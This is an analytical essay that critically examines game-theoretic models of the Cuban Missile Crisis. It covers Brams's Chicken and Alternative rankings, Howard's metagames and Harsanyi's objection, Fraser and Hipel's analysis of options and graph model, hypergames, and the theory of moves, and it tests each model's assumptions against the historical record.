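The first is President Kennedy's offer of terms in his letter of 27 October. Brams takes this to show that the United States preferred the compromise to a strike on missiles that were being withdrawn. That preference is hard to doubt, and Kennedy did not attack during the eleven days it took to remove the missiles. But the letter is weak evidence for it, because the Soviets had not yet agreed to withdraw anything when Kennedy wrote, and a player in Chicken who feared a collision might make the same offer.

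The second piece of evidence is Robert Kennedy's warning to Dobrynin: "If they did not remove those bases, we would remove them." Brams takes it to show that the United States would rather strike than let the missiles stay. More depends on this comparison than on any other, and the evidence for it here is a threat. A president who privately dreaded an air strike would also have had good reason to let his brother make that threat, just as players in Chicken threaten not to swerve.

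The third statement is also Robert Kennedy's. During the debate among the advisers, he said that an immediate attack would look like "a Pearl Harbor in reverse" and damage the country's reputation. Brams uses this to justify ranking a strike on missiles that are already being withdrawn next to last. But Kennedy was talking about a surprise attack at the start of the crisis, when the Soviets had no plans to withdraw. If his remark fits any cell in the table, it fits the bottom right one, which Brams labels "honourable" and ranks best. Brams could fairly answer that a strike after a public warning and a failed blockade differs from one without warning. That would explain why the outcome isn't dishonourable, but not why it should be the best of the four.

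Brams and Kilgour admit that nobody can verify the ranks, or even that these were the most likely outcomes.

### An air strike without a war

An air strike on missiles that the Soviets refuse to remove leads to nuclear war in Chicken, but in Alternative it eliminates the missiles and leaves the Soviets "thwarted". Most of the difference between the two models comes from this one cell.

Ranking the cell first means, strangely, that the United States would rather the Soviets refuse, so that it can bomb the missiles, than agree to take them home. Some of Kennedy's officers, including LeMay, may have had this preference, but the president's offers on 27 October suggest that he did not.

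It is also hard to rule out nuclear war in this cell. Brams mentions an air force estimate that a strike had a 90% chance of destroying all the missiles, which leaves a 10% chance that some would survive, and the Joint Chiefs had little faith in a strike on the missile sites alone. Even if the strike had destroyed them all, the Soviets might have retaliated in Europe. Brams and Kilgour cite later disclosures that the Soviets had about four times as many troops in Cuba as American intelligence had estimated, along with tactical nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. The president didn't know all this, so it can't have affected his preferences, but it affects what an "honourable" strike would have led to.

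The fear of nuclear retaliation also seems to have shaped the choice in the table. In *At the Brink of Nuclear War*, Kim and Martín (2021) used the White House tapes to follow Bundy, Rusk, General Maxwell Taylor, the secretary of defence Robert McNamara and the president through the meetings of 16 to 20 October. They asked whether the mere existence of Soviet nuclear weapons held these men back from violent options, or whether it mattered how feasible it looked for the Soviets to use them. They concluded that feasibility was a crucial predictor of which policy the Americans chose. A model in which a strike carries no risk of nuclear war leaves out a consideration that separated supporters of the strike from supporters of the blockade.

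Brams's cycle requires only that the United States prefer a strike to living with the missiles, not that a strike be its best outcome. Suppose the United States ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as compromise (4), a strike on departing missiles (3), a strike on maintained missiles (2) and capitulation (1). The preferences still cycle. But if the risk of war made a strike worse than living with the missiles, the game would fall into the fourth case above. The United States would blockade whatever the Soviets did, the Soviets would know it, and the missiles would stay in Cuba.

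### Treating the ranks as numbers

A player can also choose each option with some probability, which game theorists call a *mixed strategy*, as opposed to a *pure* one. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, count three equilibria in Chicken, the two victories and one in mixed strategies. Finding the third requires cardinal payoffs. Brams does not look for one in Alternative because he has only ranks, and treating them as cardinal payoffs would be a mistake.

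In a mixed equilibrium each player must be indifferent between its options, since otherwise it would simply pick the better one. Take Chicken, and let *s* be the probability that the United States strikes. The Soviet Union then expects

withdraw: 3(1 − *s*) + 2*s* = 3 − *s*

maintain: 4(1 − *s*) + 1*s* = 4 − 3*s*.

These are equal when *s* is 1/2. The game is symmetrical, so the Soviets also withdraw half the time. War happens when the United States strikes and the Soviets maintain, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

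In Alternative the Soviet numbers are the same, so the United States again strikes half the time. To find how often the Soviets withdraw, let that probability be *w* and compare what the United States expects from its two options:

blockade: 3*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 2*w*

strike: 2*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 − 2*w*.

A blockade and an air strike give the United States the same expected payoff when *w*, the probability that the Soviet Union withdraws its missiles, is 3/4. If the United States chooses each option with probability 1/2, the compromise has a probability of 3/8, and so does a strike on missiles that are already leaving. The other two outcomes have a probability of 1/8 each. Each side's expected payoff is 2.5, although both would get 3 from the compromise.

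The one-in-four chance of nuclear war is not far below Kennedy's own estimate, but this is a coincidence, because the probability depends on the payoffs chosen to represent the ranks. If nuclear war were worth −7 to each side in Chicken and everything else stayed the same, the ranks would not change. Maintaining the missiles would then give the Soviets 4 − 11*s*, the break-even point would be *s* = 1/10, and the probability of war would drop from 1/4 to 1/100.

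The figures in Alternative are equally sensitive to the chosen payoffs. Each side's probabilities must keep the other side indifferent between its options, so they depend on the other side's payoffs. If the Soviets value a strike on maintained missiles at −7 instead of 1, the United States strikes one time in ten instead of one in two, even though American preferences have not changed. If the United States values capitulation at −5 instead of 1, the Soviets withdraw nine times in ten.

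Brams and Kilgour run into the same problem when they look for another route to the compromise. In their model, the United States predicts what the Soviets will do, then blockades if it expects withdrawal and strikes if it expects the missiles to stay. The Soviets know how accurate the predictions are but not which prediction the Americans have made. If the predictions are right with probability *p*, withdrawing gives the Soviets an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and keeping the missiles gives them 1*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so withdrawal is better when *p* is above 1/2. Brams and Kilgour say that they use ranks as utilities only for illustration, and they show why with another game that has the same numbers for the predicted side. If that side's best outcome is worth 9 instead of 4, the predictions must be right more than 7/9 of the time.

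Even with perfect numbers, the model would not fit October 1962 well. It assumes that the Soviets chose without knowing what the Americans had done, but Kennedy had announced the blockade on television. Once the Soviets saw a blockade, they could work out that the Americans had predicted withdrawal, and their better reply in the table would have been to keep the missiles.

### What two options leave out

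In a two-by-two table, players choose once, at the same time. Brams himself objects that the crisis did not unfold this way, since the Soviets responded to a blockade already in place and the Americans kept the option of an air strike open afterwards. Zagare and Slantchev record the same objection to such tables in general, that they are static while crises consist of moves and countermoves.

If the two sides move in sequence, the compromise results only when the Soviets choose first and the outcomes have the Alternative ranks. Suppose the Soviets, facing a blockade, choose first, and the United States then decides whether to strike. With Chicken's ranks, the Soviets keep their missiles because they can foresee that the Americans will not strike. With the Alternative ranks, they withdraw because they can foresee a strike if they keep the missiles and restraint if they remove them. Ordinary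 backward induction is enough to produce this compromise. If the United States must choose first and can't change its mind, both sets of ranks lead it to strike and the Soviets to withdraw.

With the Soviets moving first, the Alternative ranks describe the last weekend of the crisis fairly well. They still depend on the second of Brams's three comparisons, which rests on a threat, or at least on Khrushchev believing it. Brams reaches the compromise with his own theory of moves, in which play starts from a cell of the table and the players look several moves ahead. Shaban and Gordji's "Threat game" relaxes the table's limits in another way, by splitting the crisis into five periods.

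Brams's model also has too few options. He defines the blockade as possibly leading to stronger action, but if the Soviets maintain their missiles despite it, he scores the result as an American capitulation. That fits only if the Americans would have blockaded and then given up, which no one in Washington proposed. Neither row covers a blockade followed by an air strike, which the administration was threatening. Kim and Martín allow for four kinds of response: immediate force, military pressure without violence, non-military measures and acceptance. Even these are few compared with the options the advisers discussed in the first week.

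The Soviet strategy "withdraw" similarly covers withdrawing in return for nothing, for a pledge not to invade Cuba, and for that pledge plus the removal of the Jupiters. Brams (2001) mentions the Soviet demand about Turkey but says only that the United States publicly ignored it. Brams and Kilgour (2017) also mention the secret agreement, as one of the concessions the Soviets tried to get from the Americans, but keep the same table. *On the Legitimating Effects of Brinksmanship* (2022), an essay about the crisis on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, criticizes political scientists for not yet fully incorporating the missile trade into their work.

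The omission may not matter much for whether the Soviets would withdraw, since the Presidium had agreed in principle to do so before anyone in Moscow asked for the Jupiters. It matters more for the end of the crisis, because by the last weekend the two leaders were bargaining over the terms of a settlement and ranked those terms differently. In Brams's table every such settlement is the same outcome, worth 3 to each side.

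## Metagames and stability analysis in the work of Howard, Fraser and Hipel

Brams tried to account for the compromise by changing the American ranks in Chicken. In 1971, the game theorist Nigel Howard had already tried to account for it by keeping the ranks and changing what the players choose. In his *metagame*, each side picks a rule for responding to what it expects the other side to do. Zagare (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, traces the idea to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose work in the 1940s founded game theory. Howard's premise that the crisis ended in a compromise still has support. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of six decades of historical writing, describes the outcome as a "dangerous draw".

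### Rules for responding

Suppose the Soviet leaders can anticipate whether the United States will blockade or strike. They then have four possible rules, because they can withdraw or maintain the missiles in each case. The table gives the Chicken outcome under each rule, with the American rank first and 4 as the best. The last two columns show two American rules, explained below.

| Soviet rule | If the US blockades | If the US strikes | Retaliatory US rule | Sure-thing US rule |
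|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always withdraw | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | strike | strike |
| Always maintain | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | strike | blockade |
| Tit-for-tat: withdraw if blockaded, maintain if struck | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | blockade | blockade |
| Yield to force: maintain if blockaded, withdraw if struck | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | strike | strike |

If the Soviets choose a rule for responding and the Americans choose an action, there are three equilibria, and none is the compromise. In two, the United States strikes and the Soviets follow either "always withdraw" or "yield to force". In the third, the United States blockades and the Soviets follow "always maintain". Tit-for-tat does not sustain the compromise because Soviet leaders who expect a blockade do better by keeping the missiles (a payoff of 4) than by withdrawing them (3).

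Howard therefore added a second level, at which the United States anticipates the Soviet rule. An American rule at this level specifies blockade or strike for each of the four Soviet rules, so there are 2⁴ = 16 American rules. Howard needed the "retaliatory" rule, under which the United States blockades only if the Soviets follow tit-for-tat and strikes otherwise.

If the Americans follow that rule and the Soviets follow tit-for-tat, the result is the compromise, worth 3 to each. Of the Soviets' three alternatives, "always withdraw" and "yield to force" lead to a strike and give them 2, while "always maintain" leads to war and gives them 1. Of the Americans' fifteen other rules, seven also answer tit-for-tat with a blockade, so the Americans still get 3, and the other eight answer it with a strike, which means war and a payoff of 1. Neither side gains by deviating, so the compromise is an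 equilibrium of the metagame, or a *metaequilibrium*.

Twelve of the sixty-four pairs of rules are metaequilibria. Eight of these end in a Soviet victory, two in the compromise and two in an American victory. Howard regarded them all as logical possibilities and thought that the choice among them depended on what the two sides communicated beforehand. To reach the compromise, each side has to convince the other that it would accept war rather than give way alone. If only one side will risk war, that side wins. For example, if Soviet leaders rule out war, their only remaining rules are "always withdraw" and "yield to force", and every remaining metaequilibrium is an American victory.

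This fits the last weekend of the crisis fairly well on the American side, since Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the United States would remove the bases if the Soviets did not. On the Soviet side, most of the evidence shows what the Americans expected the Soviets to do, such as Kennedy's remark about Soviet retaliation in Europe in the same conversation.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi was unconvinced by metagame theory. Harsanyi (1973) reviewed Howard's book *Paradoxes of Rationality*, and the two men argued over the theory in print.

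Harsanyi's objection concerns the "sure-thing" rule in the last column of the table, which picks the better American outcome in every row. It differs from the retaliatory rule only when the Soviets always maintain their missiles. In that case the Americans blockade and get 2 under the sure-thing rule, but strike and get 1 under the retaliatory rule. The sure-thing rule therefore *weakly dominates* the retaliatory one, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. Harsanyi argued that a rational player would not use a dominated rule and that a rational opponent would not believe a threat to use one. Once the Soviets expect the sure-thing rule, their best reply is to keep the missiles regardless, which gives them 4. If the Americans followed the retaliatory rule after all, the result would be war.

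Howard answered that the sure-thing rule is "the strategy of a 'sucker'", who is ready to give in to the most extreme ultimatum before bargaining starts. One of the theorems in his earlier book, *Paradoxes of Rationality*, is "that to be rational in two-person games is usually to be a sucker".

Howard was right that the United States benefits from a reputation for retaliating. It gets 3 if the Soviets believe it follows the retaliatory rule and 2 if they believe it follows the sure-thing rule. But he didn't explain why the Soviets would believe that it follows the retaliatory rule, which includes a strike that, on Chicken's ranks, the United States would regret. In the Georgia lecture slides, the Soviet plan to defy had the same flaw. And if the United States sees any chance that the Soviets will keep the missiles regardless, the sure-thing rule is strictly better for the United States.

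Harsanyi's argument also fits the events of 1962 poorly, since it ends in a Soviet victory. That outcome depends on which side responds to the other's rules. Howard let the Americans respond to Soviet rules. If the Soviets respond to American rules instead, the same reasoning ends in an American victory. The side that responds loses, and nothing in the history of the crisis shows which side that should be.

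The argument also depends on the ranking of outcomes in Chicken. Under Brams's ranking, the United States would rather strike than leave the missiles in place, so its best rule is to strike unless the Soviets always withdraw. The best Soviet reply is then to withdraw, and the compromise follows without either side using a dominated rule. So Harsanyi's objection is decisive only if Kennedy would have backed down, and the evidence for this is mainly his brother's threat.

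### Fraser and Hipel's twelve outcomes

In *Dynamic Modelling of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1982) and a 1984 book, Fraser and Hipel, of the University of Waterloo, developed Howard's approach into a method called the analysis of options. They dropped the game of Chicken and its limit of two choices per side. In their model the United States can launch an air strike, impose a blockade, do both or do neither. The Soviet Union can withdraw the missiles, leave them in place without escalating, or escalate. Escalation could mean pressure on West Berlin, attacks on American ships or a nuclear attack.

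Four yes-or-no options make sixteen combinations, and removing the four in which the Soviets both withdraw and escalate leaves twelve. Fraser and Hipel numbered these from 0 to 11 by adding 1 for an air strike, 2 for a blockade, 4 for withdrawal and 8 for escalation, so a blockade followed by withdrawal is outcome 6. The table below gives each outcome's number, followed by its American and Soviet ranks in brackets, with 12 as the best.

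| | USSR: keep missiles | USSR: withdraw | USSR: escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US: neither** | 0 (5, 12) | 4 (12, 11) | 8 (1, 1) |
| **US: air strike** | 1 (7, 7) | 5 (10, 8) | 9 (3, 3) |
| **US: blockade** | 2 (8, 9) | 6 (11, 10) | 10 (2, 2) |
| **US: both** | 3 (6, 5) | 7 (9, 6) | 11 (4, 4) |

The Americans most want the missiles gone, preferably without having to act, and dislike every outcome in which the Soviets escalate. The Soviets most want to keep their missiles undisturbed, and they also rank escalation last.

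A *unilateral improvement* is a change of options that gives a player a better outcome while the other player's options stay the same. In the table the United States moves up or down a column, and the Soviet Union moves along a row. The best American outcomes in the three columns are 4, 2 and 11, and the best Soviet outcomes in the four rows are 0, 5, 6 and 7. No outcome is on both lists, so from every outcome at least one side can improve, and the game has no Nash equilibrium unless the players randomise.

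Fraser and Hipel use a less demanding test. Before acting on an improvement, a player considers whether the other side could respond with an improvement of its own that would leave the first player no better off than before. If so, the improvement is *sanctioned*, and the player does not act on it. An outcome is stable for a player who has no improvements from it, or only sanctioned ones, and it is an equilibrium if it is stable for both players.

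Fraser and Hipel's method meets part of Harsanyi's objection because it counts only responses that benefit the side making them. In Howard's metagame, fear of a war that both sides rank last helps keep the compromise stable, but Fraser and Hipel exclude that deterrent. Under their test, the compromise in Chicken is unstable, because the United States can switch from blockade to strike and the Soviets, who have already withdrawn, have no reply that improves their outcome. The compromise is stable in their own model because the players' preferences differ from those in Chicken.

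### From the status quo to withdrawal

The analysis starts at outcome 0, with the missiles in Cuba and no American action. The Soviets prefer this outcome to all others. The Americans can improve on it by striking, blockading or doing both. The blockade is their best option and leads to outcome 2. The Soviets then do better by withdrawing the missiles, which leads to outcome 6.

The Soviets have no improvement from outcome 6. The Americans can improve by lifting the blockade, which leads to outcome 4, their favourite. But the Soviets could then improve by keeping the missiles after all, which leads back to 0. The Americans rank 0 far below 6, so their improvement is sanctioned, and 6 is stable.

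Outcome 4 is stable too. It is the Americans' best outcome, so they have no reason to leave it. The Soviets could improve by moving to 0, but the Americans would then blockade, leading to outcome 2, which the Soviets rank below 4. Each of the other ten outcomes is unstable for at least one player. For example, if the United States has bombed Cuba and the Soviets are withdrawing, the Americans could improve by replacing the air strike with a blockade, and the Soviets would have no response that improved their own position.

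The two equilibria are therefore a withdrawal with the blockade in place (6) and a withdrawal without one (4). Fraser and Hipel select 6 because the crisis can't go directly from 0 to 4, since the Soviets would have to give up their best outcome unprompted. Their model thus produces both the blockade and the withdrawal. It doesn't explain why the missiles were in Cuba, because it starts with them there.

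Much of this result follows directly from the preference ranks. In Chicken and in Brams's version, Soviet leaders facing a blockade would rather keep the missiles, but in Fraser and Hipel's model they prefer withdrawing them by one place (10 against 9). Swapping those two ranks makes outcome 2 a Nash equilibrium and outcome 6 unstable, so the crisis ends with the blockade in force and the missiles still in Cuba. Zagare thinks the preferences are not unreasonable but notes that Fraser and Hipel gave no detailed justification for them.

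Ben-Haim and Hipel (2002), in *The graph model for conflict resolution with information-gap uncertainty in preferences*, later derived the same two orderings from short lists of statements, each of which outweighs all those below it combined. The American list begins with the missiles leaving, followed by no escalation, no air strike if the missiles leave and no blockade if they leave. The last statement on the Soviet list is that the Soviet Union wants to withdraw if and only if the United States strikes or blockades. This nearly describes what the Soviets did, so the model hardly explains why they did it.

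The Presidium's notes only partly support the ranking, because the leaders who agreed on 25 October to withdraw wanted the no-invasion pledge in return and feared an American attack. The model has no option for the pledge. It allows for an attack, but the Soviets would withdraw from outcome 2 even without fearing one, because they already prefer withdrawal to remaining under a blockade.

### Why the blockade stays in place

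Outcome 6 has a blockade that never ends. Both sides would prefer outcome 4, and the real blockade did end, so Zagare argues that the model stops one step too early because its players look ahead only one move and one countermove. In the model, the Americans keep the blockade because the Soviets might bring back the missiles. But the Soviets would expect a new blockade if they did that, and would end up worse off than if they had kept the missiles out.

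The ranks support Zagare's criticism. From 4, the Soviets could gain one place by moving to 0. The Americans would respond by moving to 2, which the Soviets rank three places below 0. If the Soviets then withdrew again, they would reach 6, still one place below 4. Fraser and Hipel use this reasoning to show that 4 is stable for the Soviets. Yet when they show that 6 is stable for the Americans, they assume that the Soviets would leave 4, which contradicts the first result.

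One remedy is to look further ahead, as Brams's theory of moves does, but a longer search is not enough by itself. Brumley (2003) recalculated Fraser and Hipel's model in *HYPANT*, an honours thesis at Monash University that presents a computer program of the same name. The program searches up to ten changes ahead for something that would deter an improvement. It still finds both 4 and 6 stable, because it reaches the feared Soviet move from 4 to 0 at the second step and doesn't check whether the Soviets would really make it.

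Another remedy is to treat withdrawal as irreversible. The model lets the Soviets switch between "withdraw" and "keep missiles" at will, but in reality they dismantled forty-two missiles and shipped them across the Atlantic, which they could not undo in a day. With this change, the Soviets cannot go from 4 back to 0, so nothing deters the Americans from lifting the blockade. Outcome 6 is then unstable, 4 is the only equilibrium, and the path runs from 0 to 2 to 6 to 4, which is the actual sequence of events. This result requires no more foresight than Fraser and Hipel allowed.

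The historical record fits outcome 6 better than Zagare's criticism suggests. Kennedy kept the blockade in place for more than a week after the missiles were gone to get the IL-28 bombers out, and the model doesn't include the bombers. His demands for verification and for no new weapons also show that the Americans did worry about a Soviet return to Cuba. Fraser and Hipel's separate computational model, the state transition model, does reproduce the actual ending, but Zagare sets it aside because it is not game-theoretic.

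### Changing the preferences

Hipel and others later turned the analysis of options into the *graph model for conflict resolution*, which treats outcomes as points and possible moves as arrows between them. A one-way arrow represents a move that nobody can undo. Ben-Haim and Hipel used this version to test how far the result depends on American preferences. They swapped each neighbouring pair in the list of nine American preference statements, one pair at a time, which gave eight variations. The historical ending stays stable in all of them except the one where the United States cares more about not blockading a Soviet Union that is withdrawing than about not bombing it. Because one swap is enough to make the ending unstable, they give it a robustness of zero and conclude that the Soviets needed an accurate view of American intentions.

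The fatal swap changes whether the Americans would rather bomb or blockade if the missiles were leaving, which is also the preference that separates Chicken from Brams's game. In Chicken they would rather bomb, but there "air strike" can stand for a successful threat, while in Fraser and Hipel's model it clearly means bombs. The swap is therefore implausible in their model, and a robustness of zero is less worrying than it seems because the measure counts plausible and implausible changes in preferences equally. Swapping the two Soviet ranks discussed above does more damage and is more plausible, but Ben-Haim and Hipel kept Soviet preferences fixed.

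Ben-Haim and Hipel also report a third equilibrium, an air strike followed by withdrawal, which Fraser and Hipel did not find, although the ranks are the same in both studies. The extra equilibrium appears if an air strike is irreversible, because the Americans can then no longer replace it with a blockade. Ben-Haim and Hipel mention that an analyst might want to make that assumption but don't say whether they did. They leave this outcome out of their robustness test because it involves bombing. It would still be an equilibrium with the fatal swap, so the alternatives to the historical ending are the voluntary Soviet withdrawal they report and an American attack on missiles that the Soviets are withdrawing.

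Brumley changed both sides' preferences to see whether the Soviets would escalate. He made the Americans keener to use force and the Soviets unwilling to remove the missiles whatever the Americans did. The Soviets did not escalate, and the only equilibrium was a blockade with the missiles still in place, because the Soviets still ranked every outcome with escalation below every outcome without it. A model with those rankings can represent a stalemate but not a war that neither side wants.

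The method is still in use. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) extends it to cases where the evidence about a move is contradictory, and uses the proof-checking language Lean to verify the core of the theory. In its example, two nations choose whether to escalate. Mutual de-escalation is not a Nash equilibrium but passes Fraser and Hipel's test, much as the withdrawal outcomes do in their model of the Cuban crisis.

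### Playing different games

All the models so far assume that each side knows the other's preferences. Ben-Haim and Hipel point out that Khrushchev didn't. He expected a weak American response, partly because of the failure at the Bay of Pigs. A *hypergame* represents such a mistake by giving each player its own version of the game, which may differ from the others in the preferences, the options or even the list of players. In a first-level hypergame nobody realises that the versions differ, and in a second-level one at least one player does.

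According to Brumley, Fraser and Hipel's 1984 book analyses the crisis as an ordinary game, a first-level hypergame and a second-level hypergame. *Hypergame theory in two-person conflicts with application to the Cuban missile conflicts* (1990) also models it at several levels to explain the method. Takeshi's *Hypergame analysis of the Cuban missile crisis* (2004) is a later study.

The twelve outcomes can illustrate such a model. Suppose Khrushchev believed that the Americans would rather leave the missiles alone than strike or blockade. In the game as he saw it, outcome 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because it is his best outcome and the Americans have no reason to move from it. In the game as the Americans saw it, outcome 0 is unstable, and they moved to a blockade. Khrushchev's mistake explains both why he sent the missiles and why he then withdrew them, which a game of complete information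 cannot easily do. The modeller has to assume the mistake, but in this case there is independent evidence that Khrushchev expected Kennedy to accept the missiles.

Harsanyi had devised another way of handling such ignorance, the method of types. Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977. According to Brumley, he objected to Harsanyi's method because people in real conflicts don't work out probabilities for their opponents' preferences. Kennedy did put a rough probability on war, so the objection is too sweeping for 1962. A hypergame suits Khrushchev in the summer of that year, when he seems not to have taken the possibility of a strong American reaction seriously. It suits him less well by late October, when he was changing his estimate of the danger from one Presidium meeting to the next.

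## Brams's theory of moves

Fraser and Hipel's players look one move and one countermove ahead, which is why the blockade in their model never ends. In Brams's *theory of moves*, players look further, thinking through a chain of moves and countermoves all the way around the two-by-two table before anyone moves. He applies the theory to Alternative, his own ranking of the outcomes in 1962, and concludes that farsighted leaders would have ended at the compromise even though it is not a Nash equilibrium.

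Brams justifies this model partly on historical grounds, quoting Sorensen's recollection that Kennedy's advisers discussed the Soviet reaction to each possible American move, then the American reaction to that, and tried to follow each sequence to its end. An ordinary game tree can represent such reasoning, but Brams objects that the tree kept changing as the crisis developed, while the two sides' rankings of the four outcomes stayed more or less the same. He therefore keeps the table and lets the players move from one outcome to another.

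### The rules

Play starts with the players already in one of the four cells, called the *initial state*. Either player may move by switching its own strategy, which takes play to the other cell in the same row or column. The other player may then respond in the same way, and they alternate until the player whose turn it is declines to move. The cell where play stops is the outcome. Only the outcome affects the players' payoffs, an assumption that causes problems later.

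Two more rules govern the opening move. A player does not move from the initial state if play would then end in a state the player likes less or return to the initial state. If one player would move from the initial state and the other would rather stay, the move takes precedence.

A *nonmyopic equilibrium* is an outcome that players who reason in this way will reach from some initial state. Zagare uses a stricter definition, under which neither player, looking ahead, has a reason to leave the outcome. The two definitions give different results in some games. Macmillan Learning's textbook chapter *Theory of Moves* suggests thinking of equilibria under the first definition as "reachable outcomes" because a player may want to leave one after reaching it. In Alternative, the compromise fits both definitions.

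### Two calculations from the same starting point

Brams starts his analysis on 22 October, when Kennedy announced the blockade and the missiles were still in Cuba. In the game Alternative, this situation is cell (1, 4), the worst outcome for the United States and the best for the Soviet Union. The players work out what will happen by backward induction, starting with the last move in a full cycle around the matrix.

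Suppose the United States moves first. The table lists the states in the order play would reach them, so the reasoning starts in the bottom row and works up.

| State | Who decides | Payoff from stopping | Where play ends if it goes on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade, missiles kept (1, 4) | US | 1 | (2, 2) | strike |
| Strike, missiles kept (4, 1) | USSR | 1 | (2, 2) | withdraw |
| Strike, missiles withdrawn (2, 2) | US | 2 | (1, 4) | stop |
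| Blockade, missiles withdrawn (3, 3) | USSR | 3 | (1, 4) | bring missiles back |

If play reached the compromise in this direction, the Soviets would go back to keeping their missiles. The Americans foresee this, so they do not return from the strike to the blockade. Play ends at (2, 2), where the Americans bomb missiles that the Soviets are withdrawing.

If the Soviets move first, play goes round the other way.

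| State | Who decides | Payoff from stopping | Where play ends if it goes on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade, missiles kept (1, 4) | USSR | 4 | (3, 3) | see below |
| Blockade, missiles withdrawn (3, 3) | US | 3 | (2, 2) | stop |
| Strike, missiles withdrawn (2, 2) | USSR | 2 | (4, 1) | stop |
| Strike, missiles kept (4, 1) | US | 4 | (1, 4) | stop |

Once the Soviets have withdrawn, the Americans have no reason to strike, because a strike would give them a payoff of only 2. So a Soviet withdrawal leads to the compromise, which both sides prefer to (2, 2). Brams thinks this is what happened in 1962.

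### Why the Soviets give up their best outcome

In the top row of the second table, the Soviets have 4 and can get 3 by withdrawing, so it seems they should stay where they are. Brams nevertheless enters (3, 3) there as the result of the backward induction and describes the Soviet move as "magnanimous".

The Soviets can't count on keeping their payoff of 4. If they leave the missiles in Cuba, the United States will strike, because striking leads to a payoff of 2 and doing nothing leaves it with 1. The Soviets would then also end up with 2. They are choosing between 3 and 2, so choosing 3 is not magnanimous.

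The rules as stated do not produce this comparison. Play is supposed to end when the Soviets decline to move on their turn. And if the United States wants to move from the initial state and the Soviets do not, the American move prevails, which gives (2, 2). In *Farsightedness in Games*, Brams and Ismail (2019) fill the gap with a "two-sidedness convention". If one player would gain by moving, but the other could move instead and bring about an outcome both prefer, the other player moves, even if it would otherwise have stayed put. In Alternative, the Soviets therefore withdraw before the Americans strike, which both sides prefer to a strike.

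An ordinary game tree can represent the same idea without a special convention if the turn passes to the United States when the Soviets stay put. The American payoff is listed first.

```
USSR --- withdraws --------------------> (3, 3)
 |
 +------ stays --- US --- strikes -----> (2, 2)
                    |
                    +---- does nothing --> (1, 4)
```

The tree assumes that the Soviets withdraw after a strike, as in the first table. The United States would strike, because 2 is better than 1, so the Soviets withdraw at once.

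Both versions leave out time. The Soviets do best if they keep their missiles for as long as the Americans hold back, then withdraw just before the strike. The Americans do best if they hold back for as long as a withdrawal still seems likely. Someone has to judge when the waiting will end. Robert Kennedy's warning to Dobrynin on 27 October was meant to influence that judgement, but the theory of moves can't represent a deadline because it doesn't model how long the players wait.

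### The other starting points

Brams and Ismail report that in the Alternative game the compromise is the nonmyopic equilibrium wherever play starts. The rules alone give this result from every starting cell except (1, 4), which also requires the convention.

If play starts at the compromise, neither side moves. If the Soviets went back to keeping the missiles, the United States would strike, the Soviets would withdraw, and the United States would return to the blockade, which would bring play back to the compromise. Zagare points out that the Americans would make this strike only to get back to the compromise. The Soviets would move away from the Americans' best outcome, (4, 1). The Americans don't move from the compromise either, since a strike on departing missiles would end play at (2, 2).

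If play starts at (2, 2), the United States replaces the strike with a blockade. The Soviets could then bring their missiles back, but the Americans would strike again and the Soviets would withdraw again, ending with a payoff of 2. The Soviets therefore stay where they are and keep their payoff of 3. If play starts at (4, 1), the Soviets withdraw and the Americans switch to the blockade. The Americans would stay at (4, 1) if they moved first, because 4 is their best payoff, but the Soviets' choice to move overrides the Americans' choice to stay.

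So the rules alone lead to the compromise from every starting point except the one Brams uses for October 1962.

### Chicken under the same rules

The compromise in Chicken isn't a Nash equilibrium either, but it too is a nonmyopic equilibrium if play starts there. Brams and Ismail think this partly explains why nuclear powers have avoided war, whichever of the two games better models the 1962 crisis.

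Starting from the blockade, however, the two games differ. In Chicken, play starts at (2, 4). If the United States moves first, it strikes and causes nuclear war (1, 1). The Soviets then withdraw, and play stops at an American victory (4, 2). If the Soviets move first, they withdraw, and play stops at the compromise. The result depends on who has *order power*, the ability to decide who moves first.

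Nuclear war is a strange intermediate step in a game, because it might leave nobody able to make further moves. Brams and Ismail acknowledge this and think it makes an early Soviet move to the compromise more plausible. It seems to make that move less plausible. If a strike ends the game at (1, 1), the United States prefers to live with the missiles, which gives it 2. The Soviets can foresee this and have no reason to withdraw. If war is irreversible, then, the theory of moves predicts a Soviet victory in Chicken. Even with farsighted players, explaining the Soviet withdrawal still requires an American president who would rather strike than accept the missiles.

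Brams and Ismail also find 19 two-by-two games of conflict in which an outcome that is at least second best for both sides is not a Nash equilibrium. In 16 of them, that outcome is a nonmyopic equilibrium when play starts there. If the theory is right, this is good news for cooperation. But because the theory finds compromise stable in most such games, it is weaker as an explanation of any single case and does not reveal much about what was special in 1962.

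### Moving power and threat power

Brams has two further explanations, which rest on one side being stronger than the other.

*Moving power* is the ability to keep moving when the other side can't. It requires different rules, which let play cycle through the table repeatedly until the weaker side has to stop at one of the two cells where it has the next move. In Alternative, the Soviets have the next move at (3, 3) and (4, 1), so if the United States has moving power, they must stop at one of these, and they choose the compromise at (3, 3).

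If the Soviets have moving power, the United States must stop at (1, 4) or (2, 2), and it chooses (2, 2). The Soviets therefore get 2 when they have moving power and 3 when the United States has it. According to the Macmillan chapter, moving power does not always favour the player that has it.

American superiority is easy to document. Brams and Kilgour mention the overwhelming American military advantage in the Caribbean, the small number of Soviet missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory and the Soviet weakness in nuclear-armed submarines. But in 1962 the two sides never completed even one circuit of the game, let alone several. A circuit consists of a strike, a withdrawal, a return to the blockade and a reinstallation of the missiles.

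*Threat power* is the ability to threaten an outcome that is bad for both sides, in a game that the players expect to play again. A player with this power may accept a loss now so that the other side believes its threats later. Brams and Ismail distinguish *compellent* threats, in which a player refuses to leave its present strategy, from *deterrent* threats, in which it warns that it will switch to another. The American threat to replace the blockade with an air strike is deterrent. A strike would leave the Soviets choosing between payoffs of 1 and 2, and the better outcome for them, (2, 2), is worse for both sides than the compromise.

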